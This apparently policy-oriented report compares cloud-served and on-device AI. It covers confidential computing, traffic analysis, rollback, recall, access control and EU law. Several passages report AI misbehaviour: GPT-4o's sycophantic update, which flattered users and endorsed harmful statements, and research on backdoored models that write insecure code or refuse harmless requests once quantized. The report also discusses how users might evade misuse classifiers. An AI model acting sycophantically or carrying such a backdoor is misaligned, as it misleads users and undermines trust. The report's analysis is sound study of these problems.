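| Stateless computation | The node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The software deletes the data after answering. The node changes its storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on disk unreadable |
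| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on technical limits, not on promises | Only approved nodes have the decryption keys. They run only code that Apple has signed |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no special way in, even during a breakdown | Nodes have no remote login or debugging tools. Only predefined logs and measurements can leave |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system | The relay and the blind signatures hide who is asking. The phone encrypts each request for only a few nodes |
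| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check the other four | Apple publishes the log, the software and research tools, and pays for reports of flaws |

Non-targetability limits the damage from a break-in. Suppose the service has 5,000 nodes and a phone encrypts each request for ten of them. An attacker who controls one node could then decrypt about one request in 500, but could not choose whose.

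This kind of privacy differs from the zero data retention that OpenAI and others offer, where the provider's software could still copy a conversation and the customer relies on a contract. A practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) calls Apple's approach "zero operator access". Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a proposed scale at an industry summit in June 2026. It runs from Level 0, where privacy depends mostly on policy, to Level 3, which adds defences against tampered hardware and indirect leaks. The scale is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, because Apple wrote it and intends the highest level for its own system.

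### Apple's software on Google's machines

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June, Apple announced that it would also use Google's servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Of Apple's three server models, only AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on them.

The move separates the location of the system from control over it. Google owns the machines, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software, and that Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved. The five requirements stay the same, while the hardware that enforces them comes from other companies:

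- Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, from the rest of the physical machine.
- NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the graphics processor, where the model runs.
- Google's Titan chip checks that the machine starts up with the right software.

Apple doesn't rely on this isolation alone, because someone who controls the software outside the virtual machine might still learn something from side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Apple therefore applies its rules on publication and staff access to that software too. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the outside software for this purpose. The decryption keys stay in a separate virtual machine that receives nothing directly from outside.

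A root of trust is the component whose signature all the other evidence depends on. Apple makes this component for its own servers. On Google's servers, a stolen key or a flaw in one vendor's chip might let an impostor pass as a genuine node. Apple therefore requires evidence from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

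Signatures alone may not reveal that somebody tampered with a server before it reached the data centre, or added one that doesn't belong there. To address this, Apple keeps its own hardware ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which it can add to but not secretly rewrite. An unlisted machine should stand out even if its signatures look correct.

*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on flyingpenguin's personal blog, also objects that the Google machines lack Apple's Secure Enclave, the chip that guards keys on Apple's own servers. Its second objection is that outsiders can't compile Apple's published source code and confirm that the result matches what runs on a node. This is fair but less damaging than it sounds, because Apple also publishes the compiled programs that run on the nodes. Researchers can examine those, though it takes much longer than reading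 source code.

The other objection concerns governments. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand that Google had to obey and Apple didn't. Google could not comply with an order to hand over stored conversations, because there would be none. An order to install spying software would fail unless Apple approved the software, and that approval would appear in the public log. An order to let investigators physically tamper with the machines is harder to dismiss.

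In July 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple had begun asking iPhone users for permission before sending data to Google Cloud.

### Whether the full protections have arrived

Apple wrote in June that the Google-hosted service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

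Apple does not appear to have announced that this process is complete. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, saved the guide's contents page on 14 August. The page lists dozens of topics, none about Google Cloud, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by its last successful check on 21 October. This is weak evidence, since Apple could have finished the work without updating the contents page. But without the guide, outsiders can't easily tell which protections were working on a given date.

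The latest audit, a report by the accountants Ernst & Young in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), doesn't help either. It covers how Apple prepared nodes for service from May 2025 to April 2026, and Apple announced the move to Google more than a month after that period ended.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for tasks too large for its phones, such as summarising recordings in more languages. The service runs on servers built with Google's own AI chips and uses remote attestation and encrypted connections, according to TechInformed. Google initially postponed fuller verification by outsiders, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud*. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software by September 2026.

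Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, brings AI features such as message summaries to WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but an ordinary AI server would have let Meta read any messages sent to it for processing. Mortensen considers the design essentially the same as Apple's, although the hardware differs.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
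| Service | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
| Protected hardware | Apple's chips, or Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google Cloud | Google's own AI chips and enclaves | Protected virtual machines and graphics processors |
| Data after a task | Deleted | Deleted so far, with stored memory planned | Deleted |
| Outside checks | Public log, published software, research tools | Public software record, independent audit | Software fingerprints in an outside log |

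Google plans a memory that would let an assistant continue a conversation on another device. The server would store the memory encrypted, and only the user's devices would have the keys. For each request, a protected part of the server would decrypt the memory, use it, add anything new and encrypt it again. If a court ordered Google to produce the memory, Google could hand over only unreadable data. Google also couldn't inspect the memory for planted false notes, so the user would have to find them.

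Google hired NCC Group to examine its system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent about 100 person-days on the review and judged, in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing user data unless Google decided as an organisation to expose it. That exception matters because Google makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres. Apple reduces this dependence on a single company for the machines in Google Cloud by using two vendors' roots of trust, but Apple still decides which software its phones accept.

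### Criticism and a flaw in Apple's system

Trail of Bits published its review within days of Apple's announcement in 2024, working only from Apple's description. It called the design excellent by conventional security standards, but questioned how much attestation could guarantee when Apple owned the keys. It also warned that Apple's graphics processors had been tested less for AI work than NVIDIA's. Some Apple processors, but not NVIDIA's, had a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which could let one user of a shared machine read another's chatbot answers.

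Parts of this criticism are now out of date, because Apple has since released the research tools it promised and the machines in Google Cloud use NVIDIA's processors. The criticism is still right that if only a few predefined measurements can leave a node, engineers may not notice that users have started asking for things the model handles badly.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, July 2026) reported that a researcher at the security company had used one of the research tools, Apple's simulated node, to find a serious flaw in the software that prepares nodes for service. The flaw let him alter files on the simulated node and redirect its telemetry to his own server. Apple paid him $150,000. He did not show that anyone had attacked a live node or read a user's request.

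The flaw was in software that Apple had written and published, so a phone comparing hashes would have found nothing wrong. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. But an outsider found this one because Apple had made the software available, which most cloud providers don't do.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat widely used protected hardware:

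| Attack | Affected technology | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a phone that relied on that signature alone would send readable data to that machine. The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, also used stolen keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's protected graphics processors.

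Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix. NVIDIA said that physical security is part of the defence. These answers are reasonable for a company that rents servers and mainly fears hackers on the internet, but less satisfying for a user who wants protection from the data centre's operator, who can open the machines.

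Apple's position is harder because its 2024 design explicitly covers attackers with physical access, while its extension to Google Cloud relies partly on Intel TDX, and Intel excludes such attackers from TDX's threat model. Apple therefore needs the second root of trust and the hardware ledger. A forged Intel signature should be rejected without matching evidence from another vendor, and a machine outside the data centre should be missing from the ledger. An attacker who tampered with a genuine, listed machine might get further, but anonymous routing would limit them to the requests that happened to reach that machine.

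### What encrypted traffic reveals

Anyone who carries encrypted messages across a network can still see their size and timing. Drawing conclusions from these is called traffic analysis, and it works well on chatbots, which often send their answers a few words at a time.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), researchers at Ben-Gurion University accurately reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' encrypted answers and inferred the topic of 55%. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, tested only whether topics could be inferred, using 28 language models from major companies. For many of the models, the researchers identified 5% to 20% of the conversations about a sensitive subject such as money laundering, with no false alarms, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject.

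At those rates, an eavesdropper monitoring 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them about money laundering, would correctly identify 50 to 200 of the 1,000. The test produced no false alarms, but there could still be some among millions of conversations. Even with a few hundred false alarms, police could still use the resulting list. An internet provider or a government that controlled the network could make such a list without the chatbot company's help.

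Several companies responded by adding protections. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, add random amounts of extra text to their data streams. Microsoft considers the remaining risk to its own service too small to matter in practice, but the researchers found that none of the defences they tested removed the leak entirely.

The two studies tested ordinary chatbots, so they don't establish how much Private Cloud Compute would reveal. But attestation covers only the software on the server, so it doesn't hide the pattern of messages between the device and the server. Apple's relay hides the user's address from Apple, but the user's internet provider still knows who is connected.

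### Does monitoring need a reader?

Protected servers give a provider very little information about misuse. Apple collects the approximate size of each request and answer, the feature involved and the time taken, without linking any of it to an account. Mortensen adds that coarse tracking of fraud and abuse is still possible. Anyone who thinks that powerful models need monitoring could object as follows:

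1. Monitoring for misuse requires someone to read what users write.
2. Protected servers ensure that no one can read it.
3. Therefore providers lose this monitoring when they use protected servers.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about protected servers is true as long as the hardware and software are secure, and a provider can hardly rely on security flaws to monitor its users. The claim that someone has to read the text is more doubtful, because software can do some of the monitoring inside the protected area.

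A classifier running on such a server receives the same readable text as the model. It can refuse a request or stop an answer without reporting anything outside the server. Mistaken refusals are tolerable because an honest user can rephrase the question. Mistakes would matter much more if the software banned people automatically, because most alarms are false when misuse is rare.

If the provider published the classifier, attackers could practise evading it on their own copy indefinitely without anyone noticing. The provider could instead keep the classifier's weights secret and publish only their hash. Users would then know that everyone got the same classifier, but not what it looked for, and a government might press the provider to add political topics. The danger is smaller if the classifier can only refuse requests, though people would still lose access to some information.

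A classifier that keeps no data between requests also can't detect that one person is sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. Apple's system now includes an agent that keeps limited data from one request to the next, which ConductAtlas records as "bounded cross-request state". A check could therefore cover a whole session, though the user could still start a new one.

Single-use credentials could slow such a person down without identifying anyone. Suppose that a phone receives 200 tokens a day and sends ten with each request. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the node returns nine fresh ones, signed blindly like the originals. If it refuses the request, it keeps all ten. Someone with 100 requests, one of them wrongly refused, would spend 99 + 10 = 109 tokens. An attacker would run out after 20 refusals. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance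 for the day is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each request used one token, the figure would be 87%. The attacker could continue the next day or buy more phones, so this delays misuse more than it prevents it.

User reports are another way to find problems without general access to conversations. A person who receives dangerous advice can send it to the provider, and a signature from the node could prove that the conversation is real. This is useful when the model harms its user, but does little about a user who wants to harm others, because that user won't report a helpful answer. The victim of a fraud can report the message they received, but probably doesn't know which model wrote it.

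The protected server could also release a small, fixed amount of information. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already gives OpenAI only a category and a severity. Attestation could let users confirm that nothing else leaves the server. With daily totals for each category, a provider could notice a sudden rise in requests about weapons, though it wouldn't know who sent them.

A method called secret sharing can also reveal an account's identity after repeated flags. Suppose the number 7 would identify the account. The phone picks a random slope, 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first flagged request releases the point (1, 10), which reveals nothing about the identity because a line through it could start at any value. The second releases (2, 13), which lets the server work out the line and extend it back to x = 0, where y is 7. More complicated curves require more points, and a threshold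 of five flags would protect nearly all harmless accounts, as in the earlier calculation.

In 2021 Apple proposed a similar system, which would have checked photos on their way to its iCloud storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would not have been able to read anything until an account had about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. If the check ran on a protected server, the public log would make it difficult to lower the threshold secretly, but it wouldn't stop a government from openly ordering the change.

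These methods allow for blocking, counting and perhaps identifying repeat offenders, but they are a poor substitute for an investigator. OpenAI connected the Russian operators to their front organisation by reading memos about wages and staffing, which a classifier for harmful content would have been unlikely to flag. Anthropic found an overlooked break-in among test transcripts it had kept for months. If a server deletes everything after each answer, neither investigators nor unsupervised software can make such discoveries.

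A system can refuse requests automatically without anyone reading the data, but investigations largely require someone to read it. How much a provider loses by not being able to read user data depends on what its models can do. Anthropic requires user data to be stored for at least 30 days for its strongest models, which is incompatible with Apple's rule against keeping it. Apple built its service for an assistant that summarises messages and edits photos, where misuse that goes unnoticed seldom does much damage. It has now extended the same rule to agents that use tools to carry out tasks.

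## Updating, rolling back and recalling a model

A provider that finds a fault in a model can change the weights, usually by training the model further, or change only the safeguards and instructions around it. It can also roll back to an earlier version, or recall the model so that nobody uses it. How quickly it can do any of this depends mostly on whether it controls the machine the model runs on.

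| Act | Served model | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | The operator loads a new file onto its servers | Every device downloads a new file |
| Changing the safeguards | The operator edits a filter or an instruction, which then applies to the next request | The change comes with a software update, unless the app fetches it from a server |
| Rolling back | The operator sends requests to an old version that it kept | Every device needs a copy of the old version |
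| Recalling | The operator stops answering requests | Software on every device has to delete or disable the model |

The last column applies only if the provider still manages the software on the device. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore all four.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also encouraged their doubts, their anger and their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

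1. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
2. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear.
3. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without touching the weights.
4. On Monday it began putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did this gradually to keep the service stable.

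The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday 29 April that, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

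Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, and user approval is a poor test for it because sycophantic answers tend to please users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

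Outsiders quickly noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about it, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later said the updated model endorsed harmful statements.

A provider could hardly reverse a fault this fast on hundreds of millions of phones. The same central control had also let the fault reach everyone within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even if each of them used it on only one day a week, about 71 million people would use it on an average day.

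OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users who preferred the previous week's version could not keep it, since they had never had the weights. After the rollback, researchers who wanted to examine the faulty version could no longer run it and had to rely on saved conversations. OpenAI has since promised to announce even small changes, to let behaviour problems block a release, and in some cases to test new versions first with volunteers. Testing with volunteers would do the most to stop a fault from reaching everyone at once.

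### Models that come with the operating system

Apple's on-device model changes when the user updates the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model with iOS 26.4 and another with iOS 27, and advises developers to retest their apps with each new model. The February 2026 entry also lists improved guardrails that block fewer harmless requests, a change that the provider of a model hosted on a server could make in an afternoon.

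In *For Model Control & Metadata*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that an app built on Apple's model cannot stay on a particular version, and recommended running tests to find out what an update has broken. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells developers to record the older model's answers before the update, because Apple includes that model only in its beta programme.

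The same guide suggests keeping the app's prompts on a server as a partial way around this. The app fetches the latest prompt when it starts and saves a copy for offline use. The developer can then try a new prompt on a few users, or go back to the old one, without waiting for a new release of the app. This gives the developer roughly the power that OpenAI used on that Sunday night, but the developer still can't change the weights Apple installed.

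Until 2026 developers could also add their own weights in an adapter, a small set of weights that specialises a model for a task while the original weights stay fixed. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* gives the size of each adapter as about 160 MB, around a fifth of the size of Apple's 3-billion-parameter model. Each adapter fits only one version of the model, so a developer whose customers had different versions of iOS had to train one for each, host them all on a server and have each phone download the right one.

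That arrangement has ended. In June 2026 a developer asked for a toolkit that would work with the new operating systems, and the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, another thread on Apple's forum, was that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27. A company that had trained an adapter to follow its own style or policy could therefore no longer use it on any phone that moved to iOS 27. Apple could do this without changing the company's app, because the company controlled only an addition to a model that Apple managed.

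### Models that come with the browser

Google's Chrome browser doesn't tie its model to the operating system. It runs Gemini Nano, the small model that Google also puts on Android phones, and Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated in November 2026, explains how the model arrives and changes:

1. A website or a Chrome feature asks for a function that needs the model.
2. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and chooses a larger or smaller version, for example one with 4 billion parameters or one with 2 billion. If the computer is too weak for either, Chrome downloads nothing.
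3. Each time the browser starts, it checks for a new version and downloads it in the background while the old one keeps working.
4. When the download is complete, Chrome switches to the new model without a pause.

Every update to the main model is a complete download. Google explains that the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying only the differences could be slow. Small add-on weights for particular tasks, similar to Apple's adapters, are checked separately for updates every day, but a new main model always needs a new set of these weights.

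In a September 2025 forum exchange (Ellis and Steiner, 2025), Thomas Steiner of Google wrote that users won't know when an update has happened, and that Google deliberately hides the model's version from websites' code. An internal Chrome page shows the version, but if a site's text summaries get worse, its developer can't have the site check automatically whether Google changed the model.

Chrome already has most of the functions needed to recall a model. It deletes its on-device model when disk space runs low or when a company's administrator disables the feature, and it can do so during a task. A computer that is switched off would keep its copy until someone next started the browser.

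Rolling back is harder. Google's documentation describes no stored copy of the previous Chrome model, so a rollback would presumably require downloading the entire old version again. On Android, Google keeps the old model for up to three days. That is long enough to catch a model that crashes, but OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, even with feedback from ChatGPT's users.

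### The dispute over silent downloads

In May 2026 the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff objected to how Chrome installs its AI model on people's computers. *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, on his blog That Privacy Guy, describes a test with a new Chrome profile used only by an automated program, which visited websites and waited. The operating system's log of file changes showed that Chrome created a folder for the model and filled it in 14 minutes and 28 seconds, without prompting the user or receiving any human input. Four smaller models registered at the same time, which Hanff identified as models for checking text and sorting prompts, so the download probably included safeguards as well as the main model.

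Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file was on its reporter's Mac, where Hanff had said it would be. Google did not deny the practice. In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), it said that Chrome had offered the model since 2024, that the model powered scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that in February it had begun introducing a setting to remove the model. When the setting is off, Chrome does not download or update the model.

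Before that, refusing the download was difficult. In October 2025 a user complained that the model files came back after he had deleted them and turned off every related setting. Steiner replied in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (Steiner and vvanglro hulk, 2025) that there was no way to prevent this. Even in May 2026, 9to5Google found the new setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

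Hanff argues that the download breaks the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. His case looks strongest for people who have never used a feature that relies on the model. Google could answer that scam detection protects people who wouldn't think to ask for it, but that wouldn't justify failing to tell them about a 4 GB download.

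Hanff also points to the emissions from sending out such a large file. In the lowest of his three scenarios, 100 million computers each download 4 GB, a total of 400 million GB. He estimates that this would emit 6,000 tonnes of CO₂, and each full update would add a similar amount.

By June Google was testing a version of Chrome that downloads the model only after someone uses a feature that needs it, according to Spider's Web's *Chrome nie zje już cennej pamięci. Google da wybór* (2026). Chrome would still not ask first, so an accidental click could start the download. In August Android Authority reported that Google's help pages now listed about 20 GB of free space as a requirement for downloading the models, which take up about 4 GB once installed.

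Silent updates let Google fix a faulty model on millions of computers without waiting for users' consent, but they also let Google install things that people don't want. Google's new setting handles this conflict reasonably well because it removes the model altogether instead of leaving an old version running without fixes.

### How long a faulty version survives

Suppose that the share of devices with an update t days after its release is:

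1 − e^(−t/60)

After 30 days, about 39% of devices (1 − e^(−0.5)) have the update. If the update fixes a fault, the other 61% still run the faulty version. That share falls to 22% after 90 days and 10% after 138 days.

Apple's figures for iOS 26 show that updates to a whole operating system spread more slowly than this. The 150-day figures are from 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026), and the 265-day figures are from MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

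| Days since release | Formula | iPhones up to four years old | All iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| 265 | 99% | 86% | 79% |

Changing the 60 in the formula to 139 makes it match the 66% for all iPhones at 150 days. It then predicts 85% at 265 days, but the actual figure was 79%, so the last phones update more slowly than this kind of curve predicts. Some of them are too old to run iOS 26. Apple counts only devices that used its App Store on the day of measurement, which excludes unused phones but also some that people still use.

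Apple itself causes some of the delay. It released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, but phones still on iOS 26 showed it only in a less prominent section of the update screen until 8 October, according to MacRumors. Small, urgent updates may well spread faster than these yearly ones.

Android is slower still, because each phone maker has to prepare its own release. Schoon reports in *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update* that Google's figures for 1 December 2025 put Android 16, released that June, on 7.5% of devices and Android 15 on 19.3%. Samsung did not begin sending out Android 16 until September. These delays are a good reason for Google to deliver Gemini Nano separately, through a background service on phones and through Chrome on computers. Because Gemini Nano is delivered separately, the Android figures don't show how fast a new version of it spreads.

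Slow delivery has an advantage when the update is itself the problem. Suppose that a phone maker releases a bad update, notices after three days and replaces it with a good one. By then, according to the formula with 60, only about 5% of phones have the bad version, whereas OpenAI's update had reached all of ChatGPT by the second day. But those 5% then wait 60 days on average for the replacement. Spread over all phones, that comes to three days each:

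0.07 days before the maker noticed + 0.049 × 60 days afterwards ≈ 3 days

The average time a phone spends with the fault matches the three days the maker took to notice it because this formula always makes the two equal, however fast or slow the updates are. Slow delivery leaves a few people with the fault for months, instead of everyone for a few days. In reality, people who install updates early probably install the replacement early too, which makes slow delivery look somewhat better.

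The result makes it important to notice a fault quickly, which is harder with on-device models because the provider doesn't receive the conversations. If the maker took 30 days to notice, 39% of phones would have the bad version by then. Slow delivery has no advantage when the fault has been in the model all along, because every phone already has it. The repair then takes 60 days on average to reach a phone, while a server operator can finish in about a day.

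### Safety after compression

The model on a phone is often a compressed copy of a larger one, so a provider that tests only the original may miss faults in the version people use. For example, the science scores Krause reported for his compressed iPhone model don't show whether it still refused the same requests as the original.

Hong, Duan and colleagues tested safety more directly in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). They compressed three language models with five methods and compared them with the originals on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left the models about as trustworthy as before, and moderate rounding improved some scores. Rounding to 3 bits made them significantly less trustworthy, as did pruning half of the weights (setting them to zero). Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the added risk.

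The models are now old. The result for 3 bits also doesn't apply directly to Apple's 2-bit model, because Apple trains its model to work at that precision rather than rounding it afterwards. Even so, good general scores for a compressed model don't prove that compression preserved its safety.

An attacker could also exploit the difference between a full-precision model and its compressed version. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but badly once a user rounded the weights with common tools. Some wrote insecure code, and others refused harmless requests. A website that checks uploaded models only at full precision would pass them. The risk is greatest for people who download models from strangers and compress them themselves. Apple and Google compress their own models, so the lesson for them is mainly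 to run safety tests on the exact file they send out and repeat the tests for each update.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which means stopping its further supply, and recalling it, which means getting it back from the organisations that have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A recall can therefore consist of switching the system off remotely.

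Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

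General-purpose models such as GPT-4o come under separate rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one of these models where necessary. A provider can easily recall a model that runs on remote servers. To recall a model on phones, the provider would depend on the update channels it uses for repairs, and some copies would remain in use for months.

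The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including phones, operating systems and browsers. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions, so a phone maker can't avoid the law by moving half of a feature to its servers. A chatbot that exists only as a website generally falls outside it. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must:

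- provide free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that;
- install them automatically by default where that is appropriate, with an easy way to opt out;
- separate them from updates that add features, where this is technically feasible;
- correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the rules.

One duty, already in force since 11 September 2026, requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product.

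The rule on separating updates could matter for on-device models, because one operating-system update can contain both a security fix and a new model. Apple already separates them to some extent. In October 2026, MacRumors reports, Apple's iOS 26.7.2 update fixed a flaw that may have been exploited, so people could get the fix without moving to iOS 27 and its new model.

Neither law would clearly have forced OpenAI to undo its sycophantic update, even if both had fully applied in April 2025. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and flattery is not a security flaw. The Commission might have used its powers over general-purpose models, but it is very unlikely to have done so within five days.

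## Granting and withdrawing access to a model

Each use of a model on a remote server depends on the provider's permission. The provider can limit use, cut off a single customer, or withdraw the model entirely by refusing all further requests. A copy on the user's own machine needs no permission unless the software around it requires it, and a skilled user can often remove that software.

### How a provider controls access

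A request to a served model typically goes through these steps:

1. The customer's program sends an API key with the request. This is a long secret string that the provider issued when the customer opened an account.
2. The server looks up the key to find out which models the account may use.
3. It checks how much the account has used recently.
4. If everything is in order, the model runs. To withdraw access, the provider marks the key as invalid, and the next request fails.

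A rate limit caps how much one account can use. Suppose an account starts with 100 credits, spends one on each request and regains one every second, up to a maximum of 100. It can send at most 86,500 requests on its first day. Someone who wanted a million answers that day would need twelve accounts, so rate limits work only if accounts are hard to get. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before giving them access to certain models, and it let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days.

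Providers also refuse customers in some countries. They can check a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, but customers can get around these checks with a VPN or a reseller. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the companies are based. A company can't avoid this rule by moving its servers, but Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer to enforce it.

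In a staged release, a provider first gives access to a few trusted users. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

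A provider can cut off everyone much more easily than it can cut off one group. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. An ordinary account doesn't record its owner's nationality, so Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

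The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. A government can therefore withdraw a model that runs on remote servers by giving orders to one company, and customers may never learn the exact reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order.

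### Copies on users' devices

Providers can try to keep control of a model on a device by encrypting its weights, an option Apple has offered app developers since 2020. The phone fetches the decryption key from Apple's servers the first time an app uses the model and then stores it, so the model works offline from then on. With a licence check, the provider can also stop a copy later by not renewing its licence. The app fetches a signed licence with an expiry date and refuses to run the model after that date.

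Both methods have the same weakness, which is that they run on a machine the user controls. A processor can't calculate with encrypted weights at a useful speed, so readable weights end up in the machine's memory. The user can also replace the program that checks the expiry date with one that doesn't.

Zhichuang Sun and colleagues measured how well apps protected their models in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021). Among 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores, they found 1,468 that used machine learning, and 41% of those did not protect their models at all. When the researchers tried simple techniques on apps that did have protection, they extracted the models from 66%. If that rate held for every protected app, an outsider could have obtained models from about 80% of the 1,468:

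0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

Most of these were small models for tasks such as recognising faces or bank cards, and app developers may have improved since. However, every phone has the same file, so one person extracting and sharing it is enough to leak the model. If each of a million users had a one in 100,000 chance of extracting the weights and posting them online, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99.99%.

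### When anyone can download the weights

A provider can lose control of a model even when it chooses who receives the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not get the weights back from people who had already saved them.

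A developer that releases a model's weights deliberately gives up control over who can use it. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, only selected security partners could use it at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after these partners had tested the model for two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have no plan to publish weights in this way, and they require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

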